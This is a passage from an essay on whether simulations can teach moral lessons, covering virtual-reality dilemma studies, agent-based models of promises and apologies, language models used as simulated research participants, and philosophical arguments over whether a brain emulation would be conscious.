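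The difference may also depend on the dilemma. Sütfeld and colleagues (2019) compared written and virtual versions of driving dilemmas and found that the format made little difference. Some actions in virtual dilemmas may not be choices at all. Samuel and colleagues (2020) gave people in a driving simulator two seconds to avoid five pedestrians. When avoiding them meant hitting one person instead, 43% avoided them. When it meant hitting nobody, only 62.5% did, and the rest are unlikely to have had a moral objection to moving into an empty lane.

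### Comparing virtual choices with real ones

None of these studies includes a real version of the dilemma, so they don't show that virtual choices match real ones. If 10% of people say they would push the man and 70% push him in virtual reality, the share who would push a real man could be close to either figure or to neither. People might push the virtual man because they can see that five others are about to die, or because they know he can't die. Navarrete and colleagues do not claim that virtual actions are identical to real ones, which have much greater legal, social and emotional consequences.

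Researchers could make the comparison for milder harms using Bostyn's dilemma with three volunteers, in which participants decide who receives a painful shock. *A novel experimental approach to study disobedience to authority* (Caspar, 2021) describes another suitable procedure, in which pairs of volunteers take turns giving each other real, mildly painful shocks on an experimenter's orders, with no cover story. One group would face real volunteers, another would face virtual copies of them in a copy of the room, and a third would read a description. All three groups would need the same information, options and time to decide, because a difference in any of these could explain a difference in their choices.

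The researchers would have to record what people chose, how long they hesitated, how aroused they were, what reasons they gave and how sure they had been that someone would be hurt. To find out whether virtual reality can teach people what a real case would, they would also need to measure moral beliefs before and afterwards. They would need far more participants than most of the virtual studies have had. For example, each group would need about 290 people for an 80% chance of detecting a difference between rates of 70% and 80%.

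Even if the averages matched, Ben would not know how well his own virtual choice predicted his real one. If most people pressed the button in both versions, a person's two choices would often match even if they were unrelated, as with the two rounds of Bostyn's dilemma. To test whether virtual choices predict individual behaviour, the same people would have to face both versions, ideally some weeks apart and in different orders.

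Nobody can run the footbridge case for real, so researchers would still have to assume that a simulation accurate about small shocks is also accurate about deaths.

### Harm to the person in the headset

A more convincing simulation may also do more harm to the person who uses it. Ramirez and LaBarge, in *Ethical issues with simulating the Bridge problem in VR*, rely on what they elsewhere call the equivalence principle. If it would be wrong to give someone an experience in reality, it would also be wrong to give them that experience in a virtual setting that feels real. A setting feels real, in their sense, if people treat what happens in it as though it were real. They think this is more likely if people can see, hear and move as they normally do, and if the things around them behave as expected in the real world. The principle applies whether or not the virtual victim feels anything, because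 the harm falls on the human subject.

Ramirez and LaBarge argue that simulating the footbridge case is either impossible in practice or wrong. The practical difficulty comes from Judith Thomson's 1985 version of the case, in which the bystander is an expert on trolleys and realises for herself that the man's body would stop the trolley. A simulation has to give the participant that idea. In the study by Francis and colleagues, it came from a voice with no visible source. Participants might have taken the voice for an engineer, a researcher or even God, Ramirez and LaBarge point out, and felt less responsible. Ramirez and LaBarge also object that the man does not react when pushed, but Francis and colleagues report that he shouted.

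Researchers might avoid the problem of the voice by first letting participants practise stopping trolleys with heavy crates. Participants could then come up with the idea of using the man on their own. But Ramirez and LaBarge predict that few would do so without a prompt. If they are right, researchers would struggle to tell participants who refused to push him from those who never thought of it.

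Ramirez and LaBarge think it would be wrong to use a realistic version even if someone built one, partly because pushing a man to his death, or watching five people die, could be traumatic if it felt real. They claim that Slater's virtual version of Milgram's experiment already caused a troubling degree of trauma. That claim goes well beyond the stress and negative feelings that Slater and colleagues report. At the end of the session, the virtual woman reappeared and said she was fine, and the researchers checked participants for ill effects.

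Their other reason is that the participant has to see the man as a tool for stopping a trolley, without asking for his consent. Ramirez and LaBarge argue that a simulation that makes someone more likely to see people this way harms her character, even if it causes her no distress. They think virtue ethicists, Kantians and many consequentialists would object to this, though they only sketch each argument.

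Two minutes on a virtual bridge probably would not have this effect. Ramirez and LaBarge mention that surgeons and soldiers train in virtual reality, but those people are practising skills they want to acquire. Virtual experiences may also change people for the better. The harassment scene made people less willing to conform, and *Virtual mortality and near-death experience after a prolonged exposure* suggests that a virtual near-death experience may improve people's attitudes to life. Someone who pushed the virtual man and was horrified at herself might become less inclined to use people as tools.

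One can also accept the equivalence principle and deny that it rules out the footbridge simulation. The main reason not to stage a real footbridge case is that a man would die. Nobody dies in the simulation, so the only remaining concern is its effects on the participant, and people can consent to those, much as Bostyn's volunteers consented to painful shocks. Debriefing also helps, because a researcher can truthfully tell the participant that nobody was hurt.

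Ramirez and LaBarge reply that consent is hard to obtain, because people who know what is coming may behave differently. This is a problem if participants have to think of pushing the man themselves, but advance knowledge doesn't always spoil an experiment. Slater's participants knew that they would be giving shocks to a virtual character, and many still reacted strongly. Researchers could also ask for consent to a distressing scene with simulated deaths, without describing the choice. They could turn away anyone likely to be badly affected, though Ramirez and LaBarge note that the results would then apply only to hardier people. Debriefing also has limits, because a participant who learns that the man was never real may still be left knowing that she pushed him.

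If Ben uses the simulation on himself, most of these problems are less serious. He doesn't need to be typical of anyone else, and the unwelcome knowledge may be what he wanted. Mill would presumably let him take his own risk. A researcher who puts hundreds of strangers on the bridge needs a better justification, because they bear the distress and she gets most of the benefit.

Consent and debriefing would also matter more as the technology improved. Slater and colleagues point out that if people ever became unable to tell virtual reality from reality, the ethical problem with Milgram's experiments would return. Participants could no longer get through the session by reminding themselves that the woman wasn't there.

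## Experiments with simulated participants

The participants in the virtual studies were real people who felt real discomfort, but researchers can simulate the participants too. Instead of letting down a virtual Clara himself, Ben could watch simulated people break promises to one another and see what happens. No real person would have to stand on a virtual bridge, and he could run the experiment thousands of times. However, a person wearing a headset already has human reactions, while someone has to build those reactions into a simulated participant.

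### Agents that follow rules

The older method is an agent-based model, a program in which many agents each follow rules that a programmer wrote. The agents can be very simple, because researchers are interested in what they do together. Lasquety-Reyes (2023), in *Computer Simulations of Ethics*, describes a famous example that Thomas Schelling presented in 1978. Agents of two colours live in mixed neighbourhoods, and each objects only to being in an extreme minority. They move until most neighbourhoods are a single colour, though none of them wanted that. Someone who thought such a preference was harmless might reconsider after seeing this.

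*Good Agreements Make Good Friends* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2013) models a situation closer to Ben's problem. In this form of the prisoner's dilemma, two strangers meet once, and each can help the other. In one version, the helper loses 1 point and the other person gains 2, so if both help, each gains 1 overall. But whatever the other does, a player scores higher by not helping, so two selfish players end up with nothing.

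The model then adds promises. Before playing, one player can propose that both commit to helping. The proposer pays a small cost to arrange the agreement, and anyone who accepts it but doesn't help must pay compensation. If the other player refuses, the two don't play. The table shows what happens when a proposer meets each kind of player, if arranging the agreement costs 0.4 and the compensation is 4.

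| Partner | What the partner does | Proposer's score | Partner's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another proposer | Proposes agreements and keeps them | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Cooperator | Always helps, but never proposes | 0.6 | 1 |
| Free-rider | Helps only if someone else proposes | 0.6 | 1 |
| Faker | Accepts the agreement and breaks it | 2.6 | −2 |
| Defector | Refuses the agreement | 0 | 0 |

A free-rider does better than the proposer he meets, since he gets the help without paying for the agreement. But when two free-riders meet, each waits for the other to propose, and both get nothing. If half the population are proposers and half are free-riders, the proposers average 0.7 and the free-riders 0.5. More generally, proposers come out ahead in this comparison if

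ε < 2(b − c)/3

where ε is the cost of arranging an agreement, b the benefit of being helped and c the cost of helping. The same calculation for fakers shows that proposers beat them if

δ > c + 3ε/4

where δ is the compensation. With the numbers above, agreements have to cost less than about 0.67 to arrange, and the compensation has to be more than 1.3.

Han and colleagues then let a population of 100 players evolve. Players tend to copy those who score higher, and occasionally one switches to a random strategy. When arranging an agreement lowers a player's score only slightly, everyone in the population proposes agreements and keeps them for most of the time. When it lowers the score too much, free-riders take over, followed by defectors. Raising the compensation above a certain level makes hardly any difference.

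In this model, unconditional cooperators do better than proposers because they give up none of their payoff to make arrangements, so they can spread through a population of proposers. Defectors can then exploit them. The spread of unconditional cooperators can therefore help to destroy the arrangement that protected them.

*Apology and forgiveness evolve to resolve failures in cooperative agreements* (Martinez-Vaquero, Han and colleagues, 2015) describes a later version in which the players meet repeatedly and sometimes fail to help by mistake. A player who fails can apologise by making a payment. This keeps agreements going if the apology costs more than helping would have, but less than the full compensation. If it costs less than helping, some players break their agreements on purpose and apologise every time.

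These results follow from the models' rules but aren't obvious from reading those rules, so someone could learn from the models. There is also some evidence that the results apply to people, since Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues cite experiments in which real people cooperated more when they could make commitments first. But the programmers decided what help is worth, made sure that someone always enforces the compensation, and assumed that people copy whatever succeeds, so no player keeps a promise because he thinks he should. They also call an apology "sincere" if the player gives up enough to make it, though a real apology can be sincere without the person giving up anything.

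Luís Moniz Pereira, who worked on both models, draws broader conclusions from this research. Pereira, Han and Lopes (2021), in *Employing AI to Better Understand Our Morals*, interpret moral problems in terms of which strategies survive. They reject consensus as a criterion of what is right, since a society can agree on something bad. This seems true, but a stable strategy can also be bad, since a population of defectors may last for a long time.

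In *Simulation as a Method of Ethics*, Cardoso and Pereira make the more modest argument that thought experiments are hard to evaluate publicly, while other people can examine a program. I find this argument easier to accept.

 

Han's rules fit on a page, so anyone who thinks they make compensation too easy to collect can change the relevant rule and rerun the model.

### A measure of goodness in the program

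*Evolving Ethics*, a 2010 book by Mascaro and colleagues, describes what Lasquety-Reyes calls the first agent-based simulation of an ethical theory. The theory is act utilitarianism, which holds that an act is right if it produces the most good overall. The agents move, eat, reproduce and pass on traits, and the program measures good by adding up their physical and psychological "health". The researchers ran one batch of simulations in which agents could perform a certain act and another in which they couldn't, and compared the totals over thousands of simulated years.

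They concluded that suicide and abortion can be ethical in extreme cases, such as when food is scarce, and that rape is always wrong. The simulation contributed very little to the last conclusion, because the programmers had set the victim's loss at 70 units of health and the rapist's gain at 5. Each rape therefore lowered the total by 65 before it had any other effect. Lasquety-Reyes asks why the loss was 70 rather than 100 or 150.

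The result about suicide is more informative because it depends on how the other agents fare afterwards. But it supports a moral conclusion only if one already accepts that total health is what matters. An earlier paper from the same line of research, *Suicide as an evolutionarily stable strategy* (2001), reports that altruistic suicide can be a stable strategy and uses a separate utilitarian measure to assess whether it is ethical.

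In *Agent-based computer simulation and ethics*, a review of Mascaro and colleagues' book, Sterner (2012) complains that the book neglects the extensive evidence about how suicide, abortion and rape occur among real people. Mascaro and colleagues answer "go forth and simulate better!" to the charge that their simulations are too simple.

Mascaro and colleagues describe a method that would suit Ben well. When an agent is about to act, the researcher copies the whole simulation, then lets the act happen in one copy and prevents it in the other. They decided against this method because they thought it impractical and were more interested in kinds of acts than in single ones. But no real experiment can make this comparison. Ben cannot both help Clara and drive the van on the same Saturday, so if he breaks his promise, he will never see what would have happened had he kept it.

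### Language models as participants

The newer kind of simulated participant is a language model, a program that has learned from an enormous amount of text to predict the next word. Nobody has to write rules for its behavior. A researcher can make it answer as a person would by writing the beginning of a document in which someone is about to make a choice, and letting the model continue it.

Aher, Arriaga and Kalai (2022), in *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Multiple Humans*, did this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and the other either accepts or rejects the proposal, in which case neither gets anything. The document might say that Mr. Wagner offers Ms. Huang $4, and stop just before her decision. The researchers then look at the probabilities the model gives to "accept" and "reject". If these are 54% and 36%, with the rest going to words that make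 no sense there, the simulated chance that she accepts is

0.54 / (0.54 + 0.36) = 0.6

The researchers create each new simulated participant by changing the name. In a game where participants accept or reject a proposed split of money, the most capable model they tested accepted and rejected offers at about the same rates as people, who often turn down money when the split is unfair. Smaller models' responses did not vary with the size of the offer.

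Their simulation of Milgram's obedience experiment took more steps. The document described the shock machine and the memory test, and the model wrote what the participant did at each of the 30 shock levels. A second prompt was used to classify each response as giving the shock or not, and the program added the experimenter's next line from Milgram's procedure. The victim started pounding on the wall at 300 volts, but 75 of the 100 simulated participants continued to the end, compared with 26 of Milgram's 40 volunteers (65%). With samples this small, the difference could easily be chance.

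The simulated total is also close to the one in Slater's virtual version. But Milgram's volunteers thought they were hurting someone, Slater's knew they weren't, and the language model was continuing a story about a man with a shock machine, so the similar totals are weak evidence that the same process produced them.

### Studies the model may have read about

Aher and colleagues say that the models' training text almost certainly included descriptions of the experiments. A model could therefore reproduce Milgram's result just as a student who has seen the answers can pass an exam. This problem is called training-data contamination.

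Aher and colleagues also wrote their own obedience scenario so that the model could not simply repeat Milgram's numbers. The model may still draw on similar stories in its training data and the lesson people usually take from them. A model trained only on text from before 1963, when Milgram published his results, would be a much better test of whether a simulation could have discovered what he did. Another much better test would be to run the simulation first and then do the experiment on people.

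Contamination can also make simulated people too knowledgeable. When Aher and colleagues asked for estimates of obscure quantities, most of the participants simulated by some newer models gave the correct melting point of aluminium, 660°C. The researchers suspect that training the models to be truthful caused this. Training a model to be considerate might similarly make it worse at imitating inconsiderate people.

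In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues compared the moral judgments of GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, with those of people. In 2023 they gave the model 464 short scenarios from five published papers, including ones in which a person shouts at a waiter, takes someone else's parking space, or rescues somebody from an oncoming car. According to *How are those AI participants doing anyway?*, each prompt contained instructions, a few scenarios with ratings as examples, and the new scenario. The model's ratings had a correlation of 0.95 with the average human ratings. The researchers checked that the model had not simply memorised the scenarios.

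A correlation of 0.95 is very high, but it is easier to achieve when the scenarios range from rescuing a stranger to terrible crimes. A model that gets the broad order right can still be wrong about most close cases. It could also judge every act one point too harshly without lowering the correlation.

People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 did not. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did. Dillion and colleagues suggest that models may do worse when intuitions compete, as loyalty and sportsmanship do in the coaching example. Ben has a reason to experiment because his intuitions about Clara and the food bank also compete.

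Small changes of wording are another good test. Aher and colleagues mention work by Ullman in which GPT-3 had seemed to solve a kind of problem about other people's thoughts, but failed when he altered the problems. A researcher could alter moral scenarios in the same way. Most people would judge "Ben left Clara with the wardrobe because he was needed at the food bank" differently from "Ben left Clara with the wardrobe because he was needed at the pub", though the sentences are nearly identical. If a model gave them similar ratings, it would be responding more to the wording than to what Ben did.

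Averages also hide disagreement. Dillion and colleagues warn that a model tends to collapse many people's judgments into a single common opinion, so it can act as only one participant. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu reached a similar conclusion in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, after rerunning 14 psychology studies with an OpenAI model. In the mouse study, 84% of students pressed the button. A simulation in which everyone pressed it would be right about those students but wrong about the other 16%, who might have noticed something the rest missed.

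### Simulating people one at a time

To simulate particular people, researchers have to tell the model something about them. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to each of 1,052 American adults for about two hours, starting with their life stories. The participants also answered surveys, played economic games for real money and took part in five experiments. Two weeks later they answered the same questions again to show how consistent their answers were, since a simulation can't be expected to match people's answers more closely than they do themselves.

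The researchers then gave a model each person's interview and told it to imitate that person. The person's answers had never been published, so the model couldn't have read them. *Conditional Endorsement* (2026) reports that in the first version of the study, the simulations reproduced people's answers to a large social survey 85% as accurately as the people reproduced their own. The revised version uses Claude Opus 5.5, a much newer model, and gives the following figures for the same survey.

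| How the answers were predicted | Answers correct |
|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% |
| The most common answer in the sample, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Simulation from age, gender and similar facts | 60.4% |
| Simulation from the interview | 69.4% |
| Simulation from the interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The participants themselves, two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations based on the interviews now score 87% on the measure that gave 85% in the first version. But giving everybody the most common answer would score 75%, so the headline figure makes the simulations sound more impressive than they are. The interviews do give the simulations some information about individuals, and adding the survey answers closes most of the gap between the score for the most common answer and people's own consistency.

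The simulations were much less accurate at predicting people's choices in economic games. These included the dictator game, in which one player decides how much of a sum of money to share, and a version of the prisoner's dilemma. Simulations given only basic facts about a person had an average error of 0.27. Those given the person's survey answers and a two-hour interview about their life did no better, with an error of 0.29. People differed from their own earlier choices by 0.21.

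This agrees with the experiments on people, in which imagined choices predicted real ones poorly once participants stood to gain something. But the errors seem to go in opposite directions. People who only imagined the electric shocks expected to keep far less money than others actually kept, whereas Park and colleagues found that their simulated participants stayed too close to whatever choice would earn the most. The games differ enough from the shock experiment that this is only weak evidence, but it suggests that Ben can't correct a simulation by assuming it errs the way he does.

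### Predicting a new experiment

For moral experiments, a simulation is much use only if it can predict the results of new studies, because Ben doesn't need one to learn what people have already found out. Matching the average result of a known study doesn't show that it can do this, since the result may already be in its training text.

Larger collections of old studies don't remove this difference. Cui, Li and Zhou (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Subjects?*, reran 156 experiments from leading journals with three language models. That is a far broader test than one using four classic experiments, but journals prefer to publish effects that researchers expected and found. A model that always predicted the expected effect would do well on such a collection, even if the papers were not in its training data.

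An article from QUT, an Australian university, describes another large comparison, published in *Nature* by Ashwini Ashokkumar and colleagues. They described hypothetical respondents to GPT-4 and had it estimate how those respondents would answer in 70 American experiments with almost 120,000 real participants. The predictions correlated strongly with the results. According to the QUT article, however, predicting people's responses is different from understanding them, and simulated respondents are no direct substitute for people.

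Park and colleagues also think the record is mixed. They cite promising evidence that simulations can sometimes predict the effects of interventions that are new to the models, and clear evidence that simulations sometimes fail. Simulations tend to exaggerate the effects of experiments. Adding interviews and survey answers removed about half of this exaggeration, though the estimate is imprecise. If a simulation predicted that Ben's apology would halve Clara's disappointment, the real reduction would probably be smaller.

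Their most accurate simulation of the survey used a smaller model that they had trained on other participants' answers to the same questions, and it got 75.2% right. This method is useful when researchers want to predict the answers of a few more people, but it requires asking a lot of real people first. Nobody could train a model this way on reactions to an act that no one has yet performed.

Some researchers now combine language models with the older method. *An LLM-based Agent Simulation Approach to Study Moral Evolution* (Zhou, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as the agents in a simulation of how morality might have evolved. These agents can do much more than accept or refuse an agreement. But contamination takes a new form, because a model trained on human writing has already absorbed human morality. If its agents start keeping their promises, the behaviour may come from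 that training rather than from the simulated evolution.

### What Ben could learn from them

Of the five kinds of moral information Ben might want, simulated participants have been most accurate about what people choose, at least when the choice is an answer to a survey question. They are much less reliable about choices with money at stake, and none of these studies tested them on a broken promise between friends.

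Simulations can also show what an act causes. Agent-based models are good at this when the effects come from many people following the same rule, so Ben could use one to see what might happen if everyone broke promises for slightly better causes. He would learn much less about Clara's Saturday, because he would need a model of Clara, and even the simulations built from two-hour interviews were often wrong about individuals.

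Dillion's results suggest that a language model can be used to estimate how an act seems to people on average. A survey gives the same kind of information, without the added risk that the model's estimate is wrong. If Ben reads that most simulated people would feel guilty, he hasn't learned whether he would feel guilty, or whether they should. None of the studies shows that people can learn what an act feels like from simulated participants. Ben can read a model's statement that Clara felt humiliated without learning how that felt.

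Simulation might be more useful to Ben for finding considerations he has overlooked. Dillion and colleagues recommend using language models to develop ideas before testing them on people, and for this purpose the simulation doesn't have to be accurate. Ben could ask a model to answer as twenty different Claras. If one of them mentioned that she hated asking for help, he could decide for himself whether that mattered, and then ask the real Clara whether it was true of her. But a model that drifts towards common opinions will tend to suggest considerations that most people would have thought of anyway.

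## Whether a simulated agent would be conscious

If a language model answering as Clara writes that she felt humiliated, Ben will probably not worry that he has humiliated anyone. He might if he had emulated her brain. Popper and Hänni's reply to the simulation objection works only if such an emulation could be conscious. Philosophers and neuroscientists have argued about this for decades, and much of their disagreement is about which features of a brain a machine would have to copy.

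### The simulated storm

*Unplugging a Seemingly Sentient Machine Is the Rational Choice* (2026) argues that a simulated brain would not feel anything, just as a perfect simulation of a rainstorm could predict where lightning will strike and how many inches of rain will fall but would not wet the room with the computer in it. It adds that a perfect simulation of a kidney does not urinate. The comparison is old. Daniel Dennett wrote about simulated hurricanes in 1978, and John Searle wrote about simulated rainstorms in 1980. In *Consciousness* (2014), Giulio Tononi and Christof Koch prefer the example of a giant star, which bends the space-time around it, while a simulation of the star does not affect the space-time around the computer.

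*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) contrasts Searle's simulated hurricane, which gets nothing wet, with a simulated calculator, which really does add 7 and 5 to get 12. The hurricane objection therefore works only if consciousness is more like wetness than like addition. Someone who thinks consciousness is a kind of information processing will compare it to addition, and someone who thinks it is a biological process will compare it to rain or digestion. The hurricane example illustrates the biological view but does not support it.

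It is also unclear whether the claim that a simulated storm makes nothing wet is about things outside the simulation or inside it. Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, point out that simulated water can make a virtual body float and dissolve virtual salt. If a simulated Clara could feel anything, she might well feel wet in a simulated storm, and the fact that the room outside stays dry is no evidence about whether she could.

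In a story from Stanisław Lem's *The Cyberiad* (1965), an inventor named Trurl builds a banished tyrant a miniature kingdom in a box, with subjects for him to oppress. Trurl believes the tyrant can now be as cruel as he likes without hurting anyone, but his friend Klapaucius is horrified. Trurl protests that the subjects merely imitate suffering, as he built them to do. Klapaucius answers that anyone who behaves like a sufferer in every way is one.

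Klapaucius is right that Trurl can't dismiss the subjects just because he made them. But behaviour may be too easy a test, because machines can produce the same behaviour in very different ways. Kanai and Ma give the example of a machine with two switches, x and y, each set to 0 or 1, and an input u. At each tick the machine changes its switches as follows:

new x = y

new y = x ⊕ u

Here ⊕ gives 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same, and the machine displays x. If both switches start at 0 and the inputs are 1, 0 and 0, the display reads 0, 0, 1, 0. A recording could show the same numbers. But if someone set y to 0 after the first tick, the machine would display 0, 0, 0, 0, whereas the recording has no y to set. A table listing the correct display for every possible series of inputs would work for new inputs, unlike a recording, but it needn't have a y either.

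Kanai and Ma distinguish several things that people call simulation. A climate model simulates a storm because people interpret some of its numbers as pressures and temperatures. A machine *implements* a computation if its physical states change as the computation requires, whatever the input. It *realises* the computation if those states are also real divisions within the machine that affect what it does next, rather than just groupings an observer finds convenient. To *duplicate* a brain, a machine would have to share its physical makeup as well. Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness is computational, it requires realisation but not duplication. The objection that a simulated storm is not a real storm shows only that a simulation is not a duplicate.

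A film of Clara's brain would not realise the relevant organisation of her brain, and a table of everything she might say probably wouldn't either, but a detailed emulation might. Kanai and Ma prove that a machine that realises this organisation has the same conscious properties as the brain, provided those properties depend only on the organisation. They admit that the proof is almost immediate given this assumption. It is still useful, because anyone who denies that a detailed emulation is conscious must either reject the assumption or say which part of the organisation is missing.

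### Replacing neurons one at a time

*Absent Qualia, Fading Qualia, Dancing Qualia* (Chalmers 1995) gives the best-known argument for something like Kanai and Ma's assumption. Chalmers begins by supposing that the assumption is false. He imagines a system called Robot, which has silicon chips where he has neurons. Each chip affects its neighbours just as the corresponding neuron does, so Robot behaves exactly as Chalmers does. But on this supposition Robot has no experiences, because silicon is the wrong material.

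In the thought experiment, chips replace Chalmers's neurons one at a time until none are left, turning him into Robot while he watches a basketball game. Converters let each chip receive and send the same electrical and chemical signals as the neuron it replaced. Once two neighbouring neurons have been replaced, their chips can communicate digitally. At every stage he goes on admiring the bright red and yellow uniforms, because the way his parts affect one another never changes.

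If a person is conscious before chips replace his neurons and unconscious afterward, his experience might vanish all at once when a chip replaces one particular neuron. Chalmers finds this bizarre, since someone could then switch a whole field of experience on and off by swapping that neuron and its chip back and forth. He also argues that the fundamental laws of nature contain no other sudden jumps of this kind.

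Perhaps experience fades instead. Halfway through, a person Chalmers calls Joe would see a tepid pink and hear only a distant rumble. Yet Joe would say that the uniforms are bright red and the crowd is deafening, and he would seem to believe it. He would be conscious, rational and paying attention, but wrong about almost everything he experiences. Chalmers finds this very hard to accept as well. He concludes that experience would neither vanish nor fade, so Robot must have been conscious all along.

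Chalmers argues only that people like Joe are unlikely to exist given the actual laws of nature. He accepts that one can describe Joe without contradiction, and he does not claim to have proved his conclusion.

Even if a silicon Clara felt something when Ben let her down, it might not be what the real Clara would feel. Chalmers argues separately against this possibility. Suppose he sees red where his silicon counterpart sees blue. Somewhere in the series, two systems must differ noticeably in what they see even though at most a tenth of their parts differ. Surgeons could then give one person both versions of that tenth, with a switch between them. Each flip would change the person's experience, but they would never notice, because their behavior and judgments would stay the same. Chalmers thinks this is absurd too.

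Searle denies that Joe would be mistaken. He imagines a patient who realises that he is going blind as silicon chips replace his neurons. The patient wants to cry out, but hears his own voice calmly report seeing a red object. Chalmers replies that nothing in the patient's brain could produce this horror. The remaining neurons are doing what they did before, when they supported ordinary thoughts about basketball, and Searle surely doesn't think that the silicon is having the new thoughts.

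Ned Block denies that Joe's mind is working properly. Chalmers distinguishes Joe from people who have gone blind but insist that they can see, on the grounds that their reasoning is impaired and Joe's is not. But Chalmers calls Joe unimpaired because Joe's organisation has not changed. Mogensen (2025) explains in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that Block objects that this assumes what Chalmers is trying to prove. If experience depends on neurons, then Joe's ability to report his experience has failed badly, even though his parts still affect one another in the usual way.

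Mogensen rejects the choice between fading and suddenly vanishing. Consciousness might be a certain pattern of activity in a brain, rather than that pattern in any material. Water, similarly, is liquid H₂O, and a different liquid that looked and tasted the same would not be water. As chips replace Joe's neurons, the pattern stays the same, but it becomes less and less clear that it is *brain* activity. There is no exact point at which it stops being brain activity, just as there is no exact number of hairs at which a man becomes bald. Halfway through, it is indeterminate whether Joe has the original vivid experience, but he definitely has no duller one. So he isn't seeing pink and calling it red, and his experience doesn't stop at any particular neuron.

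This reply is clever, but it requires accepting that there may be no definite answer to whether Joe is experiencing anything at all. This is harder to believe than the claim that there is no definite answer to whether someone is bald. Mogensen describes the assumptions behind the reply as plausible but controversial, and does not use them to argue that a silicon brain would be unconscious.

Robot also differs from anything Ben is likely to build. Its chips affect one another directly, as neurons do, while Ben would run Clara as a program on an ordinary computer. Chalmers extends the series to cover this case. Tiny people could replace the chips, each doing the work of one neuron, and then gradually take over one another's jobs, keeping written records of each neuron's activity, until a single worker did everything. This worker would be much like a computer's processor, and the records like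 its memory. Chalmers thinks the whole system would still be conscious if the organisation survived, though the worker would not have Clara's experiences. He replies to similar objections that a hundred billion neurons can feel let down, even though that seems just as absurd as a worker and a pile of notes together doing so.

### Godfrey-Smith on timing

Chalmers's argument requires chips that do exactly what neurons do. Godfrey-Smith (2023), in *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, doubts that the idea of a "perfect" copy makes sense, because any two physical systems will differ in their internal timing. If a chip takes a tenth of a millisecond longer than a neuron, the two work similarly but not identically. Replacing Clara's neurons would therefore change her behaviour, at first by a millisecond in timing or a millimetre in a hand movement. Her experience might change with it, first a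 little and then a lot. Joe would then be less puzzling, because he would no longer work exactly as he did before.

Godfrey-Smith suspects that such details matter a great deal. He draws on Bruno van Swinderen, a fly researcher who thinks experience depends both on individual neurons firing and on large-scale electrical oscillations of the sort an EEG picks up. The oscillations make neurons more or less likely to fire, and the firing changes the oscillations. A neuron may be part of one group's activity or another's, depending on when it fires.

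A computer could calculate all of this, but Godfrey-Smith thinks that writing new values to memory addresses only represents the oscillations, no matter how quickly the computer does it. He thinks a conscious machine would need some physical version of the process inside it. If he is right, a program could predict everything Clara does by calculating the effects of her brain's oscillations and still leave out the activity that gives her experiences.

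Chalmers (2024), in *Taking the simulation hypothesis seriously*, answers that brains can't rely on perfect timing either. Because of biological noise, any neuron could easily have fired a femtosecond (a millionth of a billionth of a second) later. A simulation would need to be only as precise as the noise allows, and it would need to behave like a human, not exactly as a particular person would. Chalmers also denies that computers only represent oscillations. The parts of a computer affect one another in real patterns, so he thinks a simulation replicates the structure of the brain's activity at some level of abstraction. He thinks the real dispute is about which level matters.

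In a rejoinder in *Simulation Scenarios*, Godfrey-Smith explains that he objected to perfect copies because Chalmers uses them to argue that simulations could be conscious. He puts the probability that conscious, roughly humanlike simulations are possible at 10%. Chalmers favours the opposite view but regards biological theories as serious possibilities.

Chalmers's point about noise is a good answer to the worry about tiny delays. Even with such delays, it would be strange if people's experience faded as many of their neurons were replaced, yet they behaved normally and never complained that the world was getting dimmer. Small changes in behaviour are also less of a problem for Ben than for Chalmers. If the chips changed Clara's behaviour a lot, her copy would be too inaccurate for Ben to use. If they changed it by only a few milliseconds, Chalmers could still ask why she hadn't noticed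 her feelings fading. But the point about noise doesn't answer the claim that consciousness requires physical oscillations, because making a calculation more precise doesn't turn it into a physical oscillation.

### Why the hardware might matter

Integrated information theory gives a more exact reason to deny that an ordinary computer could be conscious. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness*, the theory starts with features of experience that its supporters consider undeniable, such as unity, and works out what a physical system would need to have them. Its central quantity, Φ, measures how far a system's parts influence one another as a whole while still doing different things. To find Φ, one imagines cutting the system into parts and calculates how much of its power to affect itself would be lost.

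Two systems that do the same thing can therefore have different amounts of Φ. *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes three systems of three units each that carry out the same function but have different connections, and so different causal structures. Even an inactive unit can contribute to Φ, because Φ depends on what the unit could have done as well as what it does.

Findlay, Marshall and colleagues (2024), in *Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness*, applied integrated information theory to a basic stored-program computer, which reads its instructions from memory. They had the computer simulate another simple system so completely that the two were functionally equivalent. Chandaria and colleagues report that the simulated system had 391.25 ibits of integrated information, while the 117-unit computer simulating it had less than 6. Findlay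 and colleagues also showed that this difference didn't depend on what the simulated system did. They conclude that a computer could perhaps simulate every neuron in a person's brain without having any of that person's experiences.

The computer scores so low because each part of a digital circuit usually sends signals to only a few others. *Consciousness* therefore predicts that the machine would break up into many tiny systems, each with very little Φ. The theory then allows only the most integrated of any overlapping systems to be conscious. The simulated neurons' influence on one another in the program doesn't change this because, under the theory, Φ depends on what the hardware does. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015), which criticises the theory, notes that this holds for any program, even a flawless simulation of a human brain.

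The theory doesn't require living cells, however. *What we are is more than what we do* (2021) says that an artificial brain made of silicon would be conscious in the same sense as a person if its causal structure were similar enough to a brain's. So Ben might hurt Clara's emulation if he ran it on chips connected like neurons but hurt nobody if he ran it on a laptop, even though he would learn the same things about her either way.

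Chalmers's tiny workers make this odd consequence look odder. As they take over one another's jobs, the system would have to lose its experience at some point while still describing it just as before. Supporters of the theory can accept this, because they don't think experience depends on what a system says or does. But it is the same mismatch between experience and judgment that Chalmers finds so implausible in Joe.

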